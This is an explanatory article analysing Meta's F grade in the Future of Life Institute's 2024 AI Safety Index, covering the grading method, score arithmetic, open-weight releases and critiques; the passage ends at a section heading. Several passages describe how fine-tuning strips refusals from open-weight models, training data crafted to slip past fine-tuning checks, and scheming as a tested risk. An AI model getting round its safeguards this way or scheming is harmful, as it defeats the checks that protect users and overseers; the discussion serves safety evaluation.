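# Meta's F in the 2024 AI Safety Index and the dispute over how it was graded

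## How the first AI Safety Index was made and what it gave Meta

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, on 11 December 2024. Seven outside experts graded six companies on the US letter-grade scale, from A+ to F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta, which develops the Llama AI models, received the lowest, an F.

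The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the index, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. In 2023 it issued an open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models, and 30,000 people signed it, according to Time.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said on the web page for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024) that the index was meant to give the public "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand on ...". FLI also hoped to change what the companies do by showing good practice next to bad. Yoshua Bengio, one of the reviewers, said in FLI's press release that an index can hold firms to their safety commitments and encourage their competitors to behave more responsibly.

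A letter grade suits both aims because it is easy to understand and easy for newspapers to report. Tom's Guide had Meta's F in a headline by 16 December. But a letter grade doesn't show the underlying score, and Meta's was just short of the next grade up.

### Companies, domains and evidence

The Future of Life Institute picked six companies that it expected to be capable of building the most powerful models by 2025: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Zhipu AI. It included Zhipu AI, a Chinese firm, so that the index would represent leading companies worldwide. It then divided safety practice into six domains and collected 42 indicators across them. An indicator is a single item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models.

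| Domain | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities before release; rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks; watermarking; carbon offsets |
| Safety Frameworks | 8 | Risk thresholds; conditions for pausing development |
| Existential Safety Strategy | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI; published safety research |
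| Governance & Accountability | 10 | Board of directors; protection of whistleblowers; military uses |
| Transparency & Communication | 5 | Lobbying on safety laws; leaders' statements about catastrophic risk |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety is FLI's name for plans to keep very advanced AI under human control.

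FLI included an indicator only if academic and policy communities widely recognised it as part of responsible AI development and the available evidence showed a meaningful difference between companies. It left out precautions for which it had no conclusive evidence of a difference. A precaution that all six companies took was therefore less likely to be included.

FLI gathered its material between 14 May and 27 November 2024, mostly from public research papers, company policies, news articles and industry reports. It also used measurements from other groups, including AIR-Bench 2024 and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, using 5,694 tests across 314 risk categories. The Stanford index is a list of 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses. For Meta, most of the technical evidence concerned Llama 3.1 405B,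 its flagship model at the time, although the Stanford researchers had assessed the older Llama 2.

To fill the gaps in the public record, FLI sent the companies a survey of 85 questions on seven subjects, from cybersecurity to existential safety. Some questions had checkboxes, and others required a written explanation. In one of the written questions, FLI asked any company that planned to open-source very capable systems how it would stop malicious actors from using them to cause major harm. This was directly relevant to Meta, which makes open-weight releases, meaning that it publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it.

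Meta did not engage with the questions and, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred FLI to material that was already public. OpenAI declined to take part. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. FLI announced a deduction in the Transparency & Communication domain for companies that did not engage.

### The reviewers and their instructions

Tegmark invited the seven members of the review panel. As the Future of Life Institute describes them, they were:

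- Yoshua Bengio, professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal, founder of the AI institute Mila and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing
- Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook
- David Krueger, assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI
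- Tegan Maharaj, assistant professor at HEC Montréal, who leads a lab on ecological risk and responsible AI
- Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Jessica Newman, director of the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity
- Sneha Revanur, founder and president of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation

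FLI said that it favoured academics and leaders of nonprofits in order to limit conflicts of interest.

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 27 November and then sent the panel its grading sheets. These set out the evidence on each company side by side, with links to the original sources and a definition of each letter grade for each domain. Reviewers entered a letter grade for every company they assessed, and FLI asked them to add a brief justification and suggestions for improvement. The report came out 14 days after evidence collection ended, and the grading, averaging and writing were all done in that time.

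FLI told the reviewers to grade on an absolute scale instead of ranking the companies against each other. All six companies could therefore get weak grades if they all performed weakly, which is roughly what happened. However, the sheets did include some comparisons, because FLI had coloured cells for several indicators to show which company did best or worst.

No formula connects the 42 indicators with the grades, so each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted and could also draw on outside knowledge. In the Current Harms domain, for instance, reviewers could read that Meta matches all the electricity its offices and data centres use with renewable energy, and that it had made the weights of its largest Llama model public. Each reviewer decided how important these two facts were relative to each other.

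FLI chose one group of reviewers to grade Existential Safety Strategy and another to grade Current Harms, citing differences in expertise across the panel. It invited all the reviewers to grade the other four domains, though some graded only the ones they knew best. Every domain had at least four graders. Where there were only four, each reviewer's grade made up a quarter of the score. FLI did not name the members of either group, and it published the grading sheets with the reviewers' boxes empty, so outsiders can see the averages but not the individual grades.

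FLI told reviewers in the grading sheets that it would add a small bonus to the averaged scores of xAI and Zhipu AI, reasoning that larger companies and those with the strongest models should meet a higher standard. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity. Meta would not have received it, and FLI reports that dropping it did not change the ranking.

### The 2024 scorecard

The table combines the letters on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard with the numerical scores from the body of its report.

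| Company | Overall | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | B- (2.83) | D+ (1.67) | D+ (1.57) | C+ (2.42) | D+ (1.63) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.50) | D- (0.80) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.68) | D (1.13) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | D+ (1.68) | D- (0.90) | D- (0.93) | D+ (1.43) | D- (0.88) |
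| Zhipu AI | D (1.11) | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.35) | F (0) | D (1.18) | C (2.17) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | F (0) | D (1.00) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | F (0.57) | C (2.23) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D+ (1.50) | D (1.18) | F (0.35) | F (0.17) | D- (0.80) | F (0) |

All the companies did poorly, and Meta's F was at the bottom of the range. The best grade in any domain was Anthropic's B- for Current Harms, and the panel judged every company's strategy for controlling advanced AI to be inadequate.

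Meta's scores were also less uniform than its overall grade suggests. It was the sole lowest scorer in only one domain, Transparency & Communication, where it got zero. In Safety Frameworks it tied with xAI and Zhipu AI, the two other companies that had not yet published a framework. xAI scored below Meta in Risk Assessment, Current Harms, and Governance & Accountability, but finished ahead overall mainly because of its 2.23 for Transparency & Communication, the highest score any company got in that domain.

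### From domain scores to an F

FLI converted letter grades into numbers using the American grade point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and a B+ 3.3, down to 1.3 for a D+, 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The gap between adjacent grades, or grade step, is about 0.3, except between D- and F, where it is 0.7. FLI then averaged the reviewers' numbers in each domain. Meta scored 0.17 for Existential Safety Strategy, which is the average if one reviewer gives a D and five give an F, though other combinations of letters could produce the same figure.

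FLI does not explain how it combined the six domain scores into an overall score. A plain average gives exactly the overall score that FLI printed for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Each domain therefore appears to count for one sixth, however many indicators it contains, so the four indicators under Existential Safety Strategy together carry as much weight as the ten under Governance & Accountability.

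For Meta the sum is:

(1.50 + 1.18 + 0.35 + 0.17 + 0.80 + 0) ÷ 6 = 4.00 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

FLI printed an overall score of 0.65 for Meta, and rounding cannot explain why this is lower than the average of Meta's domain scores. Rounding could change each domain score, and therefore their average, by at most 0.005, which would still leave the average above 0.66. Zhipu AI has a similar gap, with a plain average of 1.125 and a printed score of 1.11. FLI may have made an adjustment that it did not describe, or it may have made a mistake. The gap is small, and Meta is last on either figure, since xAI scored 0.75.

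The score of 0.65 became an F because FLI almost certainly treated the value of each letter as a minimum and did not round to the nearest grade. FLI does not state this rule either, but the scorecard supports it. Anthropic got a C+ for Risk Assessment with 2.67, only 0.03 below the value of a B-. OpenAI got a D- for Existential Safety Strategy with 0.93, which is much closer to a D. xAI got an F for Governance & Accountability with 0.57, which is closer to a D- than to zero. All 36 domain scores and all six overall scores fit this rule. So does FLI's current scorecard, where xAI has an F with a score of exactly 0.65.

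A D- therefore required 0.70. Meta's printed score was 0.65, and the plain average of its six domain scores was about 0.67. If FLI had rounded to the nearest grade, Meta would have received a D-, the same grade as xAI.

The cut-off affects Meta's letter grade but not its last place. An F looks like a different kind of verdict from a D-, although Meta scored only 0.10 below xAI, which got the D-. Meta was also near the top of the F band, which runs from zero up to 0.70 and is more than twice as wide as the D- band.

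### The later PDF

The Future of Life Institute has also posted a second PDF of the 2024 report, labelled 27 May 2025 but with the original date still on its cover. The original summary of Current Harms credited "Meta and Meta" with offsetting their carbon footprints, which FLI corrected to "Anthropic and Meta". The mistake is unlikely to have affected any grade, because the grading sheet had the right entry for both companies. FLI also added a missing line to the table of contents and a back cover. It changed none of the scores or letter grades, and the overall scores for Meta and Zhipu AI still do not match their domain scores.

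## The case for the F: Meta's safety practices and its open-weight releases

The panel criticized Meta mainly for lacking safety practices that its strongest competitors had already adopted, such as a published safety framework, and for letting anyone download its most powerful model, which allowed users to remove the model's safeguards. FLI published only summaries of the reviewers' comments, but much of the evidence for those comments is in FLI's grading sheets and Meta's technical papers.

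### Risk Assessment (D+)

Risk Assessment was Meta's best domain. On FLI's scale, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant that a company's assessments were not enough to gauge the level of risk.

Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta tested whether it would help people carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical or biological attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both experiments. In the cyber experiment, 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, tried one hacking challenge with only internet access and then a similar one with Llama as well. In the weapons experiment, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well, and specialists scored the plans. Meta found no significant benefit from Llama in either experiment, and judged that releasing the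 model was unlikely to increase the risk of chemical or biological attacks.

FLI noted in the grading sheets that Meta's descriptions of its experiments don't mention removing the model's safeguards first, a step FLI called critical for an open-weight model. If the participants used a version that refuses dangerous requests, the experiments may have understated how much Llama could help someone who had removed the safeguards. Anthropic had included a version of Claude without harmlessness training in its own biology trial.

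The panel also criticised Meta for leaving out risks related to autonomy, persuasion and scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). Google DeepMind had tested for all three. The criticism is fair for scheming but too sweeping for autonomy and persuasion. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper on cybersecurity risks, reports tests relevant to both. The 405B model made little progress when it attempted a simulated ransomware attack without human help. In a phishing test, it tried to trick simulated victims into compromising their own security, and human graders gave its persuasion an average of 2.62 on a five-point scale, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The phishing test used versions of Llama without safety training, so refusals could not hide what the model was able to do.

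FLI listed this paper as a source and still entered "No" for Meta under both autonomy and persuasion. Those entries are defensible if the two terms cover more than hacking and phishing. Wan and colleagues did not test, for example, whether Llama could copy itself to other computers or change people's political opinions.

Meta's other weaknesses in this domain were clearer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given outside groups access to models before release. From Meta, FLI found only a sentence about working with internal and external experts. Meta paid outsiders to report privacy flaws, such as ways to extract training data, but not other dangerous model behaviour. FLI also found no sign that Meta forecast a model's dangerous capabilities before training it. Tegan Maharaj, a reviewer, told Time that some companies were "not even doing the basics", and argued that Meta, xAI and Zhipu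 AI could start by adopting existing guidelines.

### Safety Frameworks (F) and Existential Safety Strategy (F)

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all six companies in the index pledged to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the time the panel graded them. Meta had not, but it was still within the deadline. The reviewers had five pages of evidence on the other companies' frameworks and no document from Meta to assess.

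A framework is arguably more important for a company that publishes weights, because the company needs to decide before releasing a model which capabilities would make it too dangerous to release. xAI had no published framework either, but it told FLI that it would withhold a model's weights if the model reached the level of an expert virologist or could attack critical infrastructure. FLI recorded no comparable limit for Meta.

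Meta's second-lowest score was 0.17, for Existential Safety Strategy. Zuckerberg had said that Meta aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, but FLI found no published plan for keeping such a system under control. Meta's "Responsible AI" material covered only the safety of current systems. FLI counted 21 items on Meta's lists of safety research since 2010, many of them about problems with the company's existing products. FLI's scale gives an F to a company with no strategy, so this was one of the easier grades to justify.

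### Governance & Accountability (D-)

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controlled 61.1% of shareholder votes, according to the grading sheets. Proposals to change the voting structure had failed every year since 2014. Most of Meta's directors were independent, but other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg if he wanted to release a model they considered dangerous.

This can't be the whole explanation for the D-. Google's founders also held a majority of votes at its parent company, 51.3%, yet Google DeepMind scored 1.68 and Meta scored 0.80. Google DeepMind had two internal councils that reviewed safety, and its mission statement was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". FLI found no information about a similar body at Meta, whose Oversight Board seemed to deal only with social media policies. Meta's mission statement was about building community and did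 not mention safety.

FLI also recorded that the US National Labor Relations Board had ruled against severance agreements that stopped former Meta employees from criticising the company. Meta disagreed with the ruling. The reviewers gave Meta some credit for its cybersecurity tests and for red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses). But they wrote that releasing advanced models openly had enabled misuse and undermined accountability, so Meta's release policy counted against it here as well as under Current Harms.

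### Transparency & Communication (F)

FLI defined an F in this domain as the grade for a company that actively tries to block safety regulation and disparages concerns about catastrophic risks, which was close to how the panel saw Meta's record. Meta had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest AI models, and had lobbied European institutions over the EU's AI Act. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, had called existential concerns about AI "preposterously ridiculous". Zuckerberg had not publicly warned of catastrophic risks.

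OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lobbied on the same laws, and both scored above zero. But their chief executives had signed a public statement on extreme AI risks organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, while no leader at Meta had. Meta therefore differed mostly in its leaders' attitude to catastrophic risk, and critics can reasonably ask whether a safety index should grade that.

Meta did better on disclosure. On Stanford's transparency index, Llama 2 met 60 of the 100 indicators, compared with 51 for Anthropic's Claude 3, 49 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 47 for Google's Gemini. Meta got a zero in the domain even though it had published long accounts of its safety tests, while xAI had published none and got the highest score.

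### Why open weights counted against Meta

Meta calls its models open source. The Open Source Initiative rejected that label for Llama 2 because Meta restricts how people can use the model, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. "Open-weight" is more accurate, and the difference matters here because Meta can do little to enforce its restrictions once people have the weights.

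A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests and answers, look for suspicious activity and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone who downloads Llama can run it without any of these safeguards. Meta released a filter called Llama Guard 3 alongside the model and found that it cut unsafe answers by 65% on average, but users can leave it off. Wan and colleagues recommended monitoring "benevolently hosted" models as a defence against phishing, but this would not cover a copy of Llama that a criminal runs at home.

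Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's own refusals. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and further training, known as fine-tuning, can adjust them again. *TamperBench* (2026) states that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards.

Meta can't undo a release if it later discovers a serious problem. In its survey, FLI asked companies whether they had prepared to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency. Meta could take down its download page and publish a safer version, but copies people had already made would still work.

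Meta's use policy is then the main remaining restriction, and people can ignore it. FLI pointed the panel to academic papers in which leading Chinese researchers had built Llama into military applications for the People's Liberation Army, in violation of the policy. This is good evidence that the policy could not stop a determined user, but weaker evidence that the release was dangerous, since FLI did not show that the researchers got anything from Llama that they could not have got from another model. Meta itself made Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

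The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, had also marked Meta down for this in an earlier assessment of companies' AI safety policies, giving it 48%. Meta did well for prioritising research on AI risks and lost points mainly for how it secured model weights and prevented misuse. This is only partly independent support for FLI's panel, because any assessment that rewards companies for keeping their weights secure will penalise a company that publishes them.

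Closed models are vulnerable too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their models, and *TamperBench* describes training data designed to get past the checks on such services. But the provider can inspect the data, improve its checks and cut off a customer. Google, xAI and Zhipu AI had also published weights, but only for smaller models. The reviewers objected to Meta's policy of publishing the weights of its most capable models.

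### The defence of open releases

Instead of answering FLI's survey, Meta sent five public documents, including Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In it, he argued that open models are less likely to cause accidental harm because anyone can inspect them. He applied this even to "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios".

This argument is reasonable for accidents, since outside researchers can study Llama without Meta's permission and in ways they can't study a closed model. But it doesn't address the panel's main concern, deliberate misuse. Scrutiny is also less useful after a release than before it, because Meta can't fix the copies that other people hold.

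A stronger defence is that only added risk should count. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine or another company's model, releasing Llama adds little risk. Meta designed its experiments around this comparison, which is why the control groups had internet access. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than other models already publicly available.

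Meta's tests could miss a real increase in risk, which weakens this defence. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their study of human hackers could detect only large effects. They also did not test versions of Llama fine-tuned for autonomous hacking or connected to better tools. Those limits are more serious for an open-weight model, because people can keep improving it for years after the tests. Meta conceded in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that malicious developers might find new ways around its safeguards.

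Supporters of open models also argue that they stop a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. The panel partly agreed, noting that Meta's approach might reduce some risks from concentration of power and from "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. Meta still scored only 0.17 in Existential Safety Strategy, the category where this comment appears. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, made a similar argument after failing the July 2026 edition. It complained that the index penalises open-source efforts and called open models a check on the concentration of power, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

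In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as a reason to be more selective about open-source releases (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, 2025).

### Can open-weight safeguards resist removal?

The panel's argument would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Researchers have made some progress on this since 2024 but have not solved it.

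One approach is to train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for removing a model's safeguards and measuring how dangerous it is without them. It cites earlier work in which small changes to the fine-tuning settings defeated safeguards meant to resist tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that current safeguards improve a model's basic safety but leave in place the harmful knowledge from its original training, which an attacker can sometimes get at without any fine-tuning. It also proposes a defence that makes such attacks less successful.

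Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes doing this by filtering the training data. A model that never learned how to make a weapon has less for an attacker to uncover. But developers have to filter the data before training, so this can't protect a model that is already public, such as Llama 3.1.

The panel was right in 2024 that people could easily remove Llama's safeguards, and later research supports that judgement. The research does not establish how much harm would follow, which depends on what the model can do and what else is available.

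### Benchmarks and the Current Harms grade (D)

Open weights probably affected Meta's D for Current Harms more than any of its other grades. Meta scored 1.18 and OpenAI scored 1.68, even though Llama did better than OpenAI's models on three of the four safety benchmarks in the grading sheets.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenAI model | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
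| AIR-Bench refusal score (higher is better) | 0.927 | 0.822 | 0.630 (GPT-4o) | 0.587 |
| TrustLLM trustworthiness score (higher is better) | 0.757 | 0.741 | 0.722 (o1-preview) | 0.731 |
| Scale robustness test, violations (lower is better) | 16 | 8 | 67 (GPT-4o) | 10 |
| Gray Swan arena, successful attacks (lower is better) | 1.5% | 1.3% | 4.1% (GPT-4o) | 1.9% |

Llama had the lowest AIR-Bench score of the four models, meaning it was the least likely to refuse a harmful request. It did much better on tests by the companies Scale and Gray Swan, which measure how well a model resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. Llama had 10 violations on Scale's test, compared with 67 for GPT-4o.

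These results are weak evidence of how Llama behaves once someone has removed its safeguards. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a clever prompt to get past them. *TamperBench* warns that testing only the original model can make its safeguards look more resilient than they are. A reviewer could therefore accept that Llama did well on Scale's test and still give the result little weight.

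The other evidence in this domain was mixed. Meta had a better record than OpenAI on carbon emissions. OpenAI put easily removed labels on its generated images, while Llama 3.1 had no watermarks. OpenAI said its web crawlers respected websites' requests not to collect their data, but FLI found no information about Meta's crawlers. OpenAI also exempted business customers' conversations from training. Meta used chatbot conversations and public Facebook and Instagram posts to improve the service, though people could avoid sharing their conversations by running Llama themselves.

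Open weights are the most likely explanation for the gap between Meta and OpenAI. They were the largest difference in OpenAI's favour, and FLI's summary of this domain criticised Meta specifically for nothing else. But watermarking, privacy and web crawling could also have contributed, and nobody outside FLI and the panel can separate the effects of these factors without the individual grades and comments.

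If Meta had matched OpenAI's 1.68 for Current Harms, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.73, just behind xAI's 0.75. Its grade would have risen from an F to a D-.

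## The case against the grade: what was measured, how it was scored and who scored it

Meta seems never to have contested the F in public. TIME asked the company for comment when the index came out and got no answer, but xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't reply either, so Meta's silence is only weak evidence that it accepted the grade. The nearest thing to a defence is the email in which Meta sent FLI its five public documents before the panel began grading. It began "In the interim", which suggests Meta had a fuller answer in mind, but FLI published nothing further from the company.

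Few outside experts commented on the method in detail. John McDermid, who directs a centre for the safety of autonomous systems, responded to the index in the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). He found the low scores unsurprising, because companies' safety frameworks relied on testing finished models instead of designing them to be safe. He called for a stronger "science of evaluation" but did not dispute Meta's grade. No named critic appears to have published a detailed case against the grade, so the main objections come from comparing FLI's scores with its own grading sheets.

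### A transparency grade that depended little on disclosure

Meta's zero for Transparency & Communication contributed more than any other score to its last place. Without that domain, xAI would be last with an average of 0.45, an F, and Meta would have an average of 0.80, a D-.

The grade definitions the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave reviewers for this domain were mostly about a company's stance on regulation and catastrophic risk, although the domain's name suggests that it measured how much a company discloses. FLI mentioned transparency in its definitions of an A, a B and a C, but not of a D or an F. A D was for a company that opposes safety regulation and does not acknowledge catastrophic risks. A reviewer who thought that Meta's lobbying and LeCun's remarks fitted the definition of an F could therefore give one regardless of how much Meta had published.

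FLI pointed reviewers to 18 pages on safety in Meta's Llama 3 paper and to a 35-page paper on its cybersecurity tests. Reviewers criticised xAI for publishing nothing comparable, but they also had reasons to grade it well. Musk had supported SB 1047 and had warned about extreme risks from AI since 2014, and two of xAI's co-founders had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

The breakdown of Stanford's transparency index makes Meta's lead there less impressive as evidence about safety:

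| Stanford category (2024) | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, labour and computing power (32 points) | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Model: capabilities, risks and safeguards (33 points) | 25 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Downstream: distribution, usage policies and impact (35 points) | 20 | 23 | 22 | 23 |

Much of Meta's lead came from disclosing how it built Llama 2, which bears only indirectly on safety. Meta also scored highest on questions about the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, but lowest on questions about what happens after release.

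For Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to submit reports on their own practices. Fourteen did, including Meta. xAI did not, and FLI entered "No information available" for it.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, argued that Stanford's index favours companies that sell access to models on their own servers. It pointed out that GPT-4 got half the available points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. If EleutherAI is right, Stanford's figures probably understate how much more open Meta was than OpenAI.

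Meta lost its lead in the next edition, when its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) changed many of the indicators, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But under the same change Anthropic's score fell by only 5 points, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14. Of the six companies that Stanford assessed in all three editions, Meta was the most transparent in 2023 and the least in 2025. It could no longer claim to be unusually open, though it still disclosed more than xAI, which had beaten it on FLI's transparency grade but scored 14 in its first Stanford assessment.

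FLI can fairly reply that it put "Communication" in the domain's name and published the definitions. Still, someone who sees only the scorecard would take Meta's zero to mean that the company disclosed nothing. By December 2025, the scorecard had a domain called Information Sharing instead (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, 2025).

### The survey penalty

FLI described the penalty for ignoring its survey in two ways. In the grading sheets, it told reviewers it would deduct one "grade point", or 1.0, in the transparency domain. In the body of the report, it called the deduction one "grade step", which could mean only about 0.3.

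FLI probably meant a full point both times. It used the same two terms for the bonus it considered giving xAI and Zhipu AI: a "⅓ grade step" in the sheets and a "1/3 extra point" in the report. Those amounts are equal only if a grade step is a whole point.

The scores also fit a deduction of a full point better than one of 0.3. Adding 1.0 back gives Google DeepMind 2.13 and OpenAI 1.88, close to a C. FLI's C was for companies that have acknowledged catastrophic risks but whose lobbyists typically oppose safety regulation, which describes both companies well. Adding back only 0.3 would give them 1.43 and 1.18, closer to the D for companies that don't acknowledge such risks.

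The same calculation doesn't work for Meta, because its published score is zero and FLI gave no negative scores. Every reviewer quite likely gave Meta an F, given how closely FLI's definition of an F matched the panel's criticisms, and in that case the penalty made no difference. But if the reviewers' average was 1.0, the penalty reduced it to zero. Without the penalty, Meta's overall score would then have been about 0.82, a D- and ahead of xAI. FLI did not publish the pre-penalty averages, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

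Meta may have come last because xAI returned the survey. If xAI had ignored it, as Meta did, a one-point deduction would have cut xAI's overall score from 0.75 to 0.58, below Meta's 0.65.

xAI's answers were hardly reassuring. It reported that no cybersecurity experts were working on its frontier AI in February 2024. When FLI asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release highly capable models, xAI answered "Not E's style". Reviewers could count such answers against xAI elsewhere, and they did give it an F for Governance & Accountability. But returning the form was enough to avoid the penalty.

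FLI defended the penalty as a way to encourage companies to take part and to recognise the value of openness about safety. It disclosed the deduction to the panel and told reviewers to ignore survey participation in their own grades, so that companies wouldn't lose marks twice. The penalty was therefore not hidden, but these reasons don't explain why Meta, which sent documents, should face the same deduction as OpenAI, which declined to share anything.

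The incentive did not work on Meta either. A year later, Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) called the company "the only holdout". That description must cover only some of the companies, since Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight in that edition had answered.

### The grade for an unfinished framework

For Safety Frameworks, a company earned a D under FLI's definitions if its framework might protect society, or was still in development and unpublished. It earned an F if it had no plan to develop a framework, or had one that could not prevent unacceptable risks. FLI told reviewers in its introduction to the domain that the missing frameworks, including Meta's, were still in development, so Meta met the literal definition of a D.

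Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI each averaged 0.35, which is half the value of a D-minus. With between four and seven reviewers, the only combination of letters that gives this average is an equal number of D-minuses and Fs. Apparently, half of the reviewers treated Meta's framework as unfinished and half treated it as missing.

If every reviewer had given Meta a D, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.76, and its grade from an F to a D-. A D- from every reviewer would also have been enough, giving it 0.71. Meta would still have come last, because xAI and Zhipu AI would presumably have gained the same amount.

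The reviewers who gave an F had a reasonable argument, since a pledge to write a policy protects nobody and Meta had given them no draft to assess. But FLI's definition gave credit for unfinished work, and when the reviewers disagreed about whether to apply it, FLI averaged their grades.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes a more structured approach. It sets out seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading frameworks from A to F, and suggests applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. A second round like this could have shown FLI that its reviewers were reading the same definition in two ways.

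### How far one reviewer could move the result

FLI published no measure of how much the reviewers disagreed, but its averages indicate roughly how many people graded each domain. Among panels of four to seven reviewers, only a panel of six could have produced all the published averages in five of the six domains. In the sixth, Current Harms, a panel of four would also fit.

With six reviewers, one person's grade in one domain makes up a thirty-sixth of the overall score. That sounds small, but Meta was only 0.05 short of a D-. One reviewer could have closed the gap by grading Meta a full letter higher in two domains. A full letter more in four domains would have taken Meta to about 0.76, just ahead of xAI. (These domains would have to exclude Transparency & Communication, where the survey penalty could have cancelled the gain.)

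Bommasani and colleagues handled disagreement more openly in the Stanford index. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,400 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 85.3%, a figure the team published, and settled the other 206 by discussion. Companies then had several weeks to contest their scores by email and in meetings. FLI's account of its grading process describes no discussion among reviewers and no chance for companies to respond to their grades.

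The comparison is a little unfair to FLI. Experts will disagree more about whether a company's strategy would prevent a catastrophe than about whether it has disclosed a fact, which is usually easier to settle. But greater disagreement makes it more important to publish the spread of grades, especially when a gap of 0.05 separates an F from a D-.

The result also depends on how the domains are weighted. If they were weighted by their number of indicators instead of equally, Meta would score 0.74 and xAI 0.72, so both would get a D-, with Meta ahead. That method isn't obviously better, since a domain with ten indicators need not matter more than one with four, but FLI gave no reason for preferring equal weights.

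The table compares these alternatives. FLI published only the scores in the first row.

| Change to the scoring | Meta | xAI | Meta's grade | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.75 | F | Meta |
| Leave out Transparency & Communication | 0.80 | 0.45 | D- | xAI |
| Give a D for every unpublished framework | 0.76 | 0.86 | D- | Meta |
| Weight domains by number of indicators | 0.74 | 0.72 | D- | xAI |
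| Remove a one-point survey penalty | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.75 | F or D- | Meta or xAI |
| Apply a one-point survey penalty to xAI too | 0.65 | 0.58 | F | xAI |

Meta's F and last place depend on disputed scoring choices, but changing those choices would not lift it above a D- or out of the bottom two. Even if its framework earned a D and the survey penalty were reversed by the largest possible amount, its score would stay below 0.93, short of the 1.0 needed for a D.

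### The panel's independence from FLI

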